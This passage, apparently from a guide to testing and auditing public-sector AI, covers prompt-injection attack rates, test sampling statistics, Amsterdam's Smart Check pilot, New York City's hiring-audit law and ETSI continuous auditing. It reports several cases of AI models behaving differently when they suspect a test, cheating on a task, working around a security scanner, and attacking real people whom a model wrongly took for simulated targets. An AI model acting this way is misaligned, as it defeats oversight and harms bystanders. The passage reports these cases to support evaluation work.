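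A low attack success rate against a fixed list of attacks may mean only that the defence's designers had seen the list. The city should ask whether the testers behind a provider's figure knew how the safeguards worked, and how many tries they had. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) gives this kind of detail. Its non-adaptive attacker doesn't know the defence and uses one fixed page, while its adaptive attacker gets up to ten rounds of feedback from the defended agent.

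Such tests are arguably too harsh. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers a great deal of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. In the 2026 competition, attackers could see the conversation up to the point of attack, and Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The city's applicants see much less. They submit a document and learn weeks later whether they will be paid, so they would be slow to discover which attacks work, and few would spend heavily on computing power to gain €600.

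Once one person has found a successful attack, perhaps on another product, others can reuse it. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on other models and found that attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the others 44–81% of the time. Attacks that had succeeded against the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest.

Suppose 400 of the city's applicants a year hide an instruction in a document, and caseworkers read the summaries for the usual 5% sent to a manual check, which is 20 summaries. If 1% of the attacks work, the city gets one manipulated summary every five years. If somebody posts a wording online that works half the time and these applicants use it, the city gets ten a year, even though nobody has changed the system and the success rate in the test report is still 1%.

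Dziemian and colleagues conclude that training models to resist hidden instructions is not enough, and recommend limiting what agents can do and keeping untrusted text away from the parts that control their actions. The city can do much of this easily. Its language model doesn't need access to payments, email or other applicants' files, and without it, a successful hidden instruction can spoil only one summary.

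## Testing before release and deciding whether to deploy

The city's testers have tried to break the system. Most of the risks in the impact assessment require a more routine test, in which staff run the system on realistic cases, count the errors and compare the total with a limit they set beforehand.

### From a risk to a test

To test the risk "A summary may leave out a medical certificate," the city first has to restate it as a claim that could turn out to be false.

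| Element | The city's choice |
|---|---|
| Claim | Fewer than 1 summary in 100 leaves out a document that could change the decision |
| Measure | The share of summaries with such an omission, according to two caseworkers who read the originals |
| Sample | 300 of last year's applications, drawn at random |
| Threshold | No omissions: pass. One: test 175 more, which must all be clean. Two or more: fail |
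| Authority | The official who answers for the system can refuse release |

The order matters because staff who have already seen three omissions will find reasons to excuse them, perhaps that one certificate was blurred and another was in Polish. The official also needs some distance from the project, so the head of the benefits office, who hopes to save caseworkers' time, is a poor choice.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The framework's thresholds describe levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches "High" until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards during development too.

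OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported on 1 September 2026 that its Astra model was the first to reach Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore required stronger safeguards, but someone still had to judge when they were strong enough. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) had reported that the company was rewriting its safety rules.

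### What 300 clean cases prove

Suppose the caseworkers find no omissions in 300 summaries. The formula for repeated attacks also applies here: if a fraction p of all summaries has the fault and the cases are independent, the chance of n clean cases in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

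p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 clean cases, the upper limit on the fault rate is 1%. For the city's 40,000 applications, that means up to 400 faulty summaries a year, including the 20 or so in the manual check that the impact assessment already listed.

| Clean cases | 95% upper limit | Faulty summaries a year the city cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1,200 |
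| 300 | 1% | 400 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 40 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 4 |

If the two caseworkers each spend ten minutes on every file, they need a combined 100 hours for 300 files and 1,000 hours for 3,000. Few cities would pay for the testing in the third row, and testing 30,000 files would mean reading most of a year's applications.

One omission raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the city's rule requires 175 more cases to bring it back to about 1% (4.7/475). But the extra round also raises the chance that a system with a true failure rate of 1% will pass, from about 5% with the first 300 cases alone to about 7.5%. If the city kept adding cases until the result looked good, it would eventually pass almost any system.

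The calculation also assumes that the sample resembles the applications the system will handle. If only 20 of the 300 files contain Arabic documents, a clean result is consistent with a failure rate of up to 14% for such files, so the city should draw a separate, larger sample of them. If tired reviewers notice only four in five omissions, the limit for the whole sample rises from 1% to 1.25%. The calculation does not apply to red-teaming, because attackers look for the worst case rather than sampling at random.

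### Shadow runs, pilots and staged release

A shadow run tests how the system handles this year's applicants, which old files cannot show. The system processes live cases, but nobody uses its output. For three months, the ranking model scores all 10,000 incoming applications while caseworkers choose their 500 checks as before, without seeing the scores. The analysts learn whether data fields are missing and whether the scores have shifted since training, and no applicant waits longer because of the model.

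A shadow run does not by itself show whether the model is right. If the model selects an application that the caseworkers passed, somebody has to open the file to find out which decision was wrong. The city therefore needs to check the applications that the model selected, those that the caseworkers selected, and a random sample of those that neither selected. A shadow run also cannot show how people will react to the output, such as whether a caseworker will treat a high rank as proof of fraud.

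A limited pilot can show how the system's output affects real decisions for a small group, but it also exposes that group to real harm. If one of the city's ten districts uses the system for three months, it will process about 1,000 applications and make 50 checks. These are enough to discover whether caseworkers have stopped opening original documents, but too few to compare single parents with everyone else. Other districts should keep the old method during the same months. Otherwise, the effects of a recession that starts in the second month could be mistaken for effects of the model.

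Staged release extends the system to more people in steps, with conditions for stopping at each one. Each step adds cases and so can reveal rarer failures. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides safeguards among research, internal use and public release. The middle stage proved useful when OpenAI found, during internal use of a long-running model, that the model had taken a series of actions to get around a security scanner. Each action could look acceptable, but nobody would have approved the result. OpenAI paused internal use and built new tests from such incidents. Problems can still get past every stage, as with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

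### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam has tried almost exactly what the fictional city is planning. It began designing Smart Check in 2019, when the Dutch public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. The scandal, in which nearly 35,000 parents were falsely accused, brought down the government in 2021. Amsterdam wanted to show that a city could do better. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw* investigated the result, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes what happened.

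Smart Check would take over the first screening of welfare applications, where caseworkers decide which ones to send to investigators. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and more than half of their investigations of applications find no wrongdoing. The city wanted to investigate fewer applications and find real errors in a higher share of those it investigated. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

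The model used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. It was trained on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports points out that investigators had labelled more than half of the training cases "investigation worthy", but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of applicants in practice.

The city assessed the project extensively beforehand. Its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists a data protection impact assessment, a security scan and a human rights assessment using IAMA, the Dutch original of the FRAIA method. The data protection officer, a city commission on personal data and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project.

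The Participation Council's 15 members included benefit recipients and their advocates. Their comments led the city to use fewer variables and to drop age, but in March 2022 they wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. They argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so the algorithm was disproportionate.

The city went ahead, and ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-investigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants, so this worked like a shadow run. To judge the results, the city had to decide what "fair" meant. Lighthouse Reports calculated these figures for the original model:

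| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model is harsher on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures but harsher on Dutch applicants by the last, because flags against them are more often mistaken. The figures imply that investigators considered about 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch applicants worth investigating. When this rate differs between groups, no adjustment can equalise every measure. The difference may reflect bias in the earlier investigations.

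Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted each group to bear an equal share of needless investigations. The model failed by that standard. It was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do. They had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

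The analysts then reweighted the training data. They gave less weight to cases of non-Western applicants with real errors and more weight to those without errors, and did the opposite for Western applicants. The gap by nationality nearly disappeared, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the analysts had corrected only for nationality, and Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

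The live pilot ran for several months in spring and summer 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had but was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved a closer look. The bias had also returned in the opposite direction, with the model now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others.

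The model probably flagged too many people because half the cases in its training data were suspicious, while few are in practice. A higher cut-off score would have helped. The reversal is harder to explain, and chance may have contributed. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of everyone, a 22% gap would mean that it wrongly flagged 88 women and 72 men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. If the model wrongly flagged 30%, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

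Accounts of the pilot also disagree about the comparison group. According to the Pulitzer Center, a human reviewed the same applications as the model. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model had fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The Algorithm Register describes staff checking the labels the model had assigned. These checks could spare some people an investigation, but they would not show whom caseworkers would have chosen without the model.

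The project team wanted about 12 more months to refine the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, who ran social affairs for the city, refused and ended the pilot in November 2023. The city estimates that it spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, or roughly €330 per application in the pilot.

### Did the process work, or should Amsterdam never have begun?

On one reading, this is how testing should go. The city looked for bias, found it, tried a remedy, tested again with real applicants and gave up when the remedy failed. It also disclosed versions of the model to journalists and ran the journalists' tests on data that privacy law prevented it from sharing. The journalists had to trust the totals the city reported from these tests, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, but few governments have allowed as much scrutiny.

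Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, considered the project a bad idea from the start. He argued that reweighting by nationality could still leave migrant women, or those in certain postcodes, worse off, and that such biases would be hard to detect. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* (April 2026), the researcher Hilde Weerts makes the related point that people can only really establish discrimination once it has happened. If so, a city cannot rule out discrimination without first exposing someone to it.

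The pilot settled only part of this dispute. It showed that the safeguards on paper had missed serious faults, and that a live test could find them while few cases were involved. But the Participation Council had also objected on grounds of proportionality, and even a perfectly fair model would not have answered that objection. Elected politicians could have decided the question before anyone built the model. The city council heard about Smart Check only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) rightly credits the Participation Council with valuable input on the design, but this description understates the Council's opposition, as it had asked the city to stop.

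When Amsterdam stopped the Smart Check pilot, it went back to screening by caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. It has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. The city's register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still describes the model as treating groups more equally and assessing applications better than staff do. The entry doesn't mention the pilot's findings.

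### Safety cases

A safety case connects, in one argument, the separate documents an official may receive when deciding on release, which may include an impact assessment, a red-team report, test results and a pilot evaluation. *Safety Cases* (2024) defines it as a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting, and notes that six British industries use the method.

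The writers start with a main claim and divide it into smaller ones until evidence can support each. The city might claim that no eligible family will lose its home because of a check. This depends on provisional payments going out within ten working days and on families knowing how to report a missing one. Payment records from the pilot can support the first claim. If the city has no evidence for the second, it can now see the gap. The weakness of the method is that its writers usually want the system released, so they look for evidence that supports the main claim, and a reviewer should be paid to look for evidence against it.

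In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding the results it achieves. Training needs its own safety argument because a model can do damage before release. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration, since new abilities make AI harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. By November it had introduced safety cases and reviews both before a model moves from research to staff use and before release. OpenAI also reports that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. This is good evidence that staff can stop a model, but whether they can do so in time depends on what the model can do in those 35 seconds.

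### When a model suspects a test

Any safety case built on tests assumes that the system will behave in use as it did when tested. This assumption failed in Amsterdam, though not because the model recognised that it was being tested. Advanced language models add that difficulty. They can often recognise a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may then behave differently.

In one evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment test, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A model can consider this without acting on it, but Anthropic's own audit, which used tools that read the model's internal states, looked for cases in which awareness of a test shaped a real choice. It found them in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for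 Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the blogger cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

Other evidence on the effect is mixed. A second blogger, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. It cheated 34% of the time, but 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice chose the line because it had been the most revealing prompt change in earlier experiments. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues in which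 reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested.

A model may also behave worse because it mistakes a real situation for a test. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

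Evaluators can also make tests harder to recognise. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the newest model from each of the three big American developers did best in its family. Evaluators can use the same method to find their most recognisable tests and replace them. They should not rely on a model to say when it suspects a test, because models can recognise one without saying so.

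Developers with access to a model's internals can suppress the signals associated with awareness of being tested and run the test again. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) recounts that when Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model in some cases became more likely to misbehave. The original test had therefore made the model look safer than it was. An evaluator who cannot do this can decline to give a verdict, and one outside evaluator did so because the model appeared to recognise the test.

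The fictional city cannot inspect its provider's model, but it can avoid obviously fake test data, such as an applicant called Test Person living at 1 Example Street. It can also repeat its omission test during the shadow run, using real documents that have just arrived. If caseworkers found no omissions in 300 old files and then find six in 300 new ones, either the old files were easier or the model handled the two sets differently. The city may not be able to tell which, but it can no longer use the first result to justify release.

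## Yearly bias audits: New York City's hiring law

Tests before release describe a system at one moment, but an auditor can repeat the same measurement every year once the system is in use. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to New York City's Local Law 144, reports that in July 2023 the city became the first place in the world to require yearly bias audits of commercial software. The law covers software for hiring and promotion. The main calculation it requires compares how often the software favours people of each sex and race. Employers must publish the result, but the law doesn't define what counts as a bad result.

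### Which tools need an audit

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates and "substantially" assists or replaces an employer's judgment. This includes software that screens applications, even if a human makes the final choice, but not software that searches a CV database for people who have not applied. The job must belong to an office in the city, at least part-time.

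The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) narrows "substantially" to cases where the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's.

An employer that bases 40% of its decision on a tool's score, 35% on the CV and 25% on a written test needs an audit, because the score counts for more than any other factor. Another employer using the same tool would not need one if it gave the score and the CV 40% each. Each employer decides for itself whether it needs an audit, and applicants cannot see the weights.

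These are the main rules for employers that the law covers:

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Frequency | An audit no more than one year old whenever the tool is in use |
| Auditor | Anyone impartial who did not help build, sell or use the tool, and who has no job with or financial interest in the employer or vendor; the city keeps no list of approved auditors |
| Data | Records from real use, which several employers may pool; test data if there are too few records |
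| Groups | Two sexes, seven categories of race and ethnicity, and the 14 combinations |
| Publication | Date of the audit, source of the data, the figures for each group, the number of people whose sex or race is unknown, and the date the employer began using the tool |
| Notice | Ten business days' warning to candidates who live in the city |
| Penalty | Up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones; each day of use counts separately |

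The notice must explain how to ask for another selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one.

### Calculating the impact ratio

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants that the tool moves forward. The impact ratio compares that rate with the highest one:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 400 men and 350 women apply for a job, and the tool selects 120 men and 84 women. The selection rates are 30% and 24%, so the impact ratio for women is 24 ÷ 30 = 0.80.

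Under the four-fifths rule in American employment law, federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.80 as evidence that a selection method puts a group at a disadvantage. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) quotes the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for workplace discrimination, as calling this "merely a rule of thumb". The example shows why it can't be more than that, since selecting one woman fewer would have put the ratio at 0.79, below the threshold.

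Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. According to the city's guidance, the law requires no specific action after a bad result, although other laws still prohibit discrimination. To comply with Local Law 144, an employer must publish its ratio, whether it is 0.40 or 0.99.

A confidence interval shows how much chance could have affected the ratio. The usual method works with the ratio's logarithm, whose standard error here is:

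√(1/84 − 1/350 + 1/120 − 1/400) ≈ 0.122

Multiplying this by 1.96 gives 0.239 for a 95% interval. Since e^0.239 is about 1.27, the interval runs from 0.80 ÷ 1.27 to 0.80 × 1.27, or roughly 0.63 to 1.02. The 750 applications are therefore consistent both with a tool that strongly favours men and with one that treats both sexes alike. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, the interval would be 0.74 to 0.86.

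The city's rules do not require an interval, even though some groups are tiny. In the rules' worked example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which avoids publishing such unstable ratios. The published summary must still explain the omission and give the group's number of applicants and selection rate, so a reader who knows the formula can calculate the ratio. In the reports collected for *Null Compliance*, 20% of the ratios were missing for this reason, most of them for indigenous people.

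### How a good ratio can mislead

More data would not solve every problem, because pooling employers' records can hide disparities. Suppose two employers each have 100 male and 100 female applicants. The tool selects 60 men and 40 women at the first, and 40 men and 60 women at the second. Each employer has a ratio of 0.67, but if they pool their records, as the rules allow, the ratio is 1.00, meaning equal selection rates. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Dunham (2026) reports on a Stanford study that found a similar weakness, with tools passing bias audits while still discriminating by race and role.

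The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool chooses well. With enough applicants, a lottery would score close to 1.00. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues that civil rights law sets a better test, which is whether a screening method measures what the job requires. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) also warns that the Trump administration is attacking the part of the law that lets people challenge a method for its unequal effects. If that attack succeeds, employers will face less legal risk from a low ratio in a published audit.

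Many tools give each applicant a score and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. The auditor then has no selections to count, so the rules use a scoring rate instead, which is the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants. The impact ratio is a group's scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group.

Comparing the shares of each group that score above the median works badly for an employer that interviews only the best few. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, which gives a ratio of 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and they are 15 men and 5 women, the ratio for interviews is 0.33. The fictional city would have the same problem with its benefits model, because it manually checks the people in the model's top 5%, and nothing happens to people just above the median.

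### What employers published

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University acted as job seekers in October and November 2023. They searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed profiles of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked the students' findings and then emailed the employers to ask what the students had missed.

| | Employers | Published an audit | Published a notice |
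|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had published both. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent by email. However, the 5% may be inflated, because the researchers had added employers already known to have published audits to the list from which they drew their sample.

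Neither figure measures the compliance rate, because an employer without an audit may use no such tool, may have decided that the law does not apply to it, or may be breaking the law. The researchers call this "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell these cases apart. Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. They may all have been right, but outsiders could not check. The researchers would remove much of employers' discretion to decide whether the law applies by covering any tool that reduces an applicant's data to a score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result.

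Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.80. Gerchick and colleagues later collected the 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024 and reported that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.80. Part of the difference comes from counting audits instead of ratios, since a full audit contains 23 ratios. If each ratio independently had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.80, about 42% of full audits would contain at least one that low. Some low ratios would be due to chance in small groups, which is another reason not to treat a single one as proof of discrimination.

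The unpublished audits raise a more serious doubt. People in the audit industry told researchers on a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. That choice could be rational for an employer, because a published ratio of 0.70 is evidence for a lawsuit, while the city's fines for daily violations cannot exceed $547,500 a year and have rarely been a threat. These accounts come from interviews, but they would explain why the published ratios look better than the auditors' descriptions of the market.

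### Missing data and auditors' choices

Many applicants do not state their sex or race, and the city forbids auditors to infer it. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of audits lacked this information for some applicants, and several lacked it for most.

Suppose another 100 people applied in the example above without stating their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, it would have selected 84 of 450 women, and the ratio would fall to 0.62. If it selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.36. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.80. They acknowledge that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the others, the share fell to 28%.

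The data auditors have may reveal little about the employer. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably include results from the same underlying analyses, which the pooling rule could allow. About 16% of reports used test data. In some of these, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the audit did not measure the tool.

Auditors also calculated impact ratios differently. An impact ratio cannot exceed 1 under the city's definition, but 54% of audits contained one that did, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules also largely let auditors decide how to gain access to a tool and what evidence to collect.

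The employer or vendor chooses and pays the auditor who makes these decisions. One auditor declared whether tools had "passed", sometimes when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. The auditor may have been lenient towards paying clients, or clients whose tools failed may have kept the reports private. A public register of every audit would help show which explanation is right, and Gerchick and colleagues recommend requiring employers to submit their audits to one.

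Employers have also been inconsistent about repeating the audits each year. Of 25 audit reports from 2023, the researchers could match only 13 with a report from 2024, and some of the 2024 reports appeared to reuse data from the same period as the year before. Other employers posted the new report at the old web address, which removed the earlier report needed for a comparison. Even an audit done on time may describe a model that the vendor has since replaced.

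### The State Comptroller examines the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, so the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 hotline by calling it to complain. Three-quarters of their test calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of the violation. Both publish with DCI, a consultancy that sells bias audits and so benefits when employers expect stricter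 enforcement.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and how companies had posted the results. The department had not used its own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office. All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published an audit, so the review did not cover employers that had published none.

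The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The first point is weak, because an agency that waits for complaints and loses most of the calls will see little evidence. The department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints, monitor the yearly deadline and ask for demonstrations of tools. But it declined to investigate why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Those two changes would have helped most in reaching employers that publish nothing.

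The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November note to clients. The department also has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and algorithmic decision-making is among its early priorities. The city council has also ordered a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees, in City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026). Neither change sets a pass mark for Local Law 144's audits or removes employers' discretion over whether the law applies.

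### What the law has achieved

The case for the law rests mostly on what employers do before they publish anything. *Null Compliance* criticises the law severely but credits it with making employers record outcomes, discuss what their tools do and ask whether they need them. The law has also created a market for auditors and led employers to publish figures that nobody outside these companies had seen. Both studies of the published audits depended on those figures.

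One employer told the researchers that it no longer uses the tools for jobs in New York City, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found others doing the same, although the city was not enforcing the law. Whether applicants are better off depends on who screens them instead. Amsterdam learned of its caseworkers' own biases only by testing them, but Local Law 144 does not require employers to calculate an impact ratio for human recruiters.

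## Continuous monitoring and automated auditing in operation

Continuous auditing uses software to repeat checks every day or week between yearly audits. Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki (2022), in *Continuous Auditing of Artificial Intelligence*, define it as a (nearly) real-time electronic system that supports auditors by continuously and automatically checking an AI system against relevant norms and standards. They expect internal auditors to use it most, because the software needs constant access to the system.

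Automated auditing overlaps with monitoring, but the two serve different people. The head of a city's benefits office might look at a dashboard every morning to see whether checks are piling up, while the auditing software alerts the auditor only when a result breaches a criterion.

### The tools of 2022

Minkkinen and colleagues scored existing tools and frameworks, giving one point for each of six criteria: the tool works in near real time, repeats regularly, collects data, runs automatically, uses predetermined criteria, and serves a legal requirement. Their table lists 38 tools and frameworks. Eight scored five or six points, 11 scored three or four, and 19 scored two or fewer. (The text of the paper gives slightly lower counts.)

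Only three met all six criteria. Two were guidance documents from the data protection regulators of Singapore and the UK, and the third was capAI, an Oxford procedure for checking conformity with the EU AI Act. None is a program the city could connect to its benefits system. Microsoft's Fairlearn, which is software, scored five.

The scores are based on what a document describes, whether or not anyone has run it on a live system. They also include points for features that have little to do with being continuous. For example, an ethics review process called Z-Inspection received three points although it is not automatic, repeated or real-time.

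Newer proposals are more detailed. *ARC-2* (2026) covers autonomous robots and includes rules for responding safely when a moving robot breaches a limit. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) treats auditing as a statistical problem, in which the auditor uses noisy and incomplete data to estimate the risk that a system is breaking a rule. The most complete procedure comes from the European standards body ETSI.

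### ETSI's audit loop

ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) describes a preparatory step and a set-up step, followed by a cycle of four steps. The city could apply it to the provisional payments that protect families during a long check:

| Step | What the city does |
|---|---|
| Gather requirements | Lists the laws, standards and internal rules that apply, including the right to social assistance |
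| Turn them into measurements | Names a quality dimension (timely payment), a risk (a family misses its rent), a metric (the share of overdue checks with a provisional payment) and a threshold (at least 90%) |
| Collect evidence | Software reads the payment dates in the case files every night |
| Compare | This month 20 checks ran past ten working days and 17 families got a provisional payment, or 85% |
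| Report | The status changes to "non-compliant", and the auditor and the head of the benefits office receive the figures |
| Correct and repeat | Staff find that payments stall when bank details are missing and change the form; next month's figure shows whether that worked |

The second step takes the most work. For every requirement, the city must state how often to measure it, which records to use, how long to keep the evidence and why it chose the threshold. It records this in a settings file that the auditing software reads. People with a stake in the result approve the file at the start and after any significant change, which makes it harder for staff to quietly loosen a threshold after a month of poor results. A new cycle starts on a schedule, whenever the city deploys a new model, or after an event such as a security alert.

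ETSI leaves a risk out of the assessment if the organisation has accepted it, which could weaken the whole exercise. The city's official signed to accept the risk that a hidden instruction might slip through in a file whose originals nobody opens. Under ETSI's rule, the city would not have to measure how often that happens, even though accepted risks are the ones without a complete safeguard.

Both worked examples in the specification use fictional companies. In one, a software assistant is allowed to leak personal data in up to 0.5% of its outputs and log entries. The measured rate is 0.3%, and the status is "conformant". Across 40,000 outputs, 0.3% would be 120 leaks. The measured rate includes only the leaks that the scanning software caught. If the software catches half of all leaks, the true rate is 0.6%, which is above the limit. ETSI tells organisations to document this kind of uncertainty,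 but the sample report gives no margin of error.

### Who reviews the results

In ETSI's self-assessment path, the provider reads its own report and records its status. In the third-party path, it gives the report and evidence to an outside body, which reaches its own conclusion. A certification body can also connect its software to the provider's evidence, so that a certificate renews or lapses automatically. ETSI calls this a "living certificate".

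The outside paths are less independent than they appear, because in all of them the organisation under audit chooses the scope, defines the metrics and runs the measurements. An outside auditor may verify or formally accept those choices, but still relies on evidence the organisation collected. If the city never measures how long single parents wait, a certification body that receives the city's live data will not find out.

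ETSI also lets one organisation's audit draw on another's. The city's software could query the language model provider's latest results and include them in its own report, which would help the city assess the part of the system it cannot inspect. This works only if the provider offers such a connection.

The auditing software can fail too. Minkkinen and colleagues describe a possible endless chain in which every auditing system needs another to audit it. They recommend keeping the software simple and transparent so that a person can check it directly. The city could also test the alarm by inserting a made-up overdue case and checking whether anyone gets a message. It should treat missing data as a failure, because if the connection to the case files breaks, the software will find no problems to report.

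### Post-market monitoring under the AI Act

The AI Act makes some form of this compulsory. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers of high-risk systems to run a post-market monitoring system, based on a written plan, which collects and analyses data on how a system performs after release and evaluates whether it still complies. The city is a provider because it built the ranking model, so the duty applies to it. ETSI offers its method as one way to meet the duty and acknowledges that the Act does not require that method.

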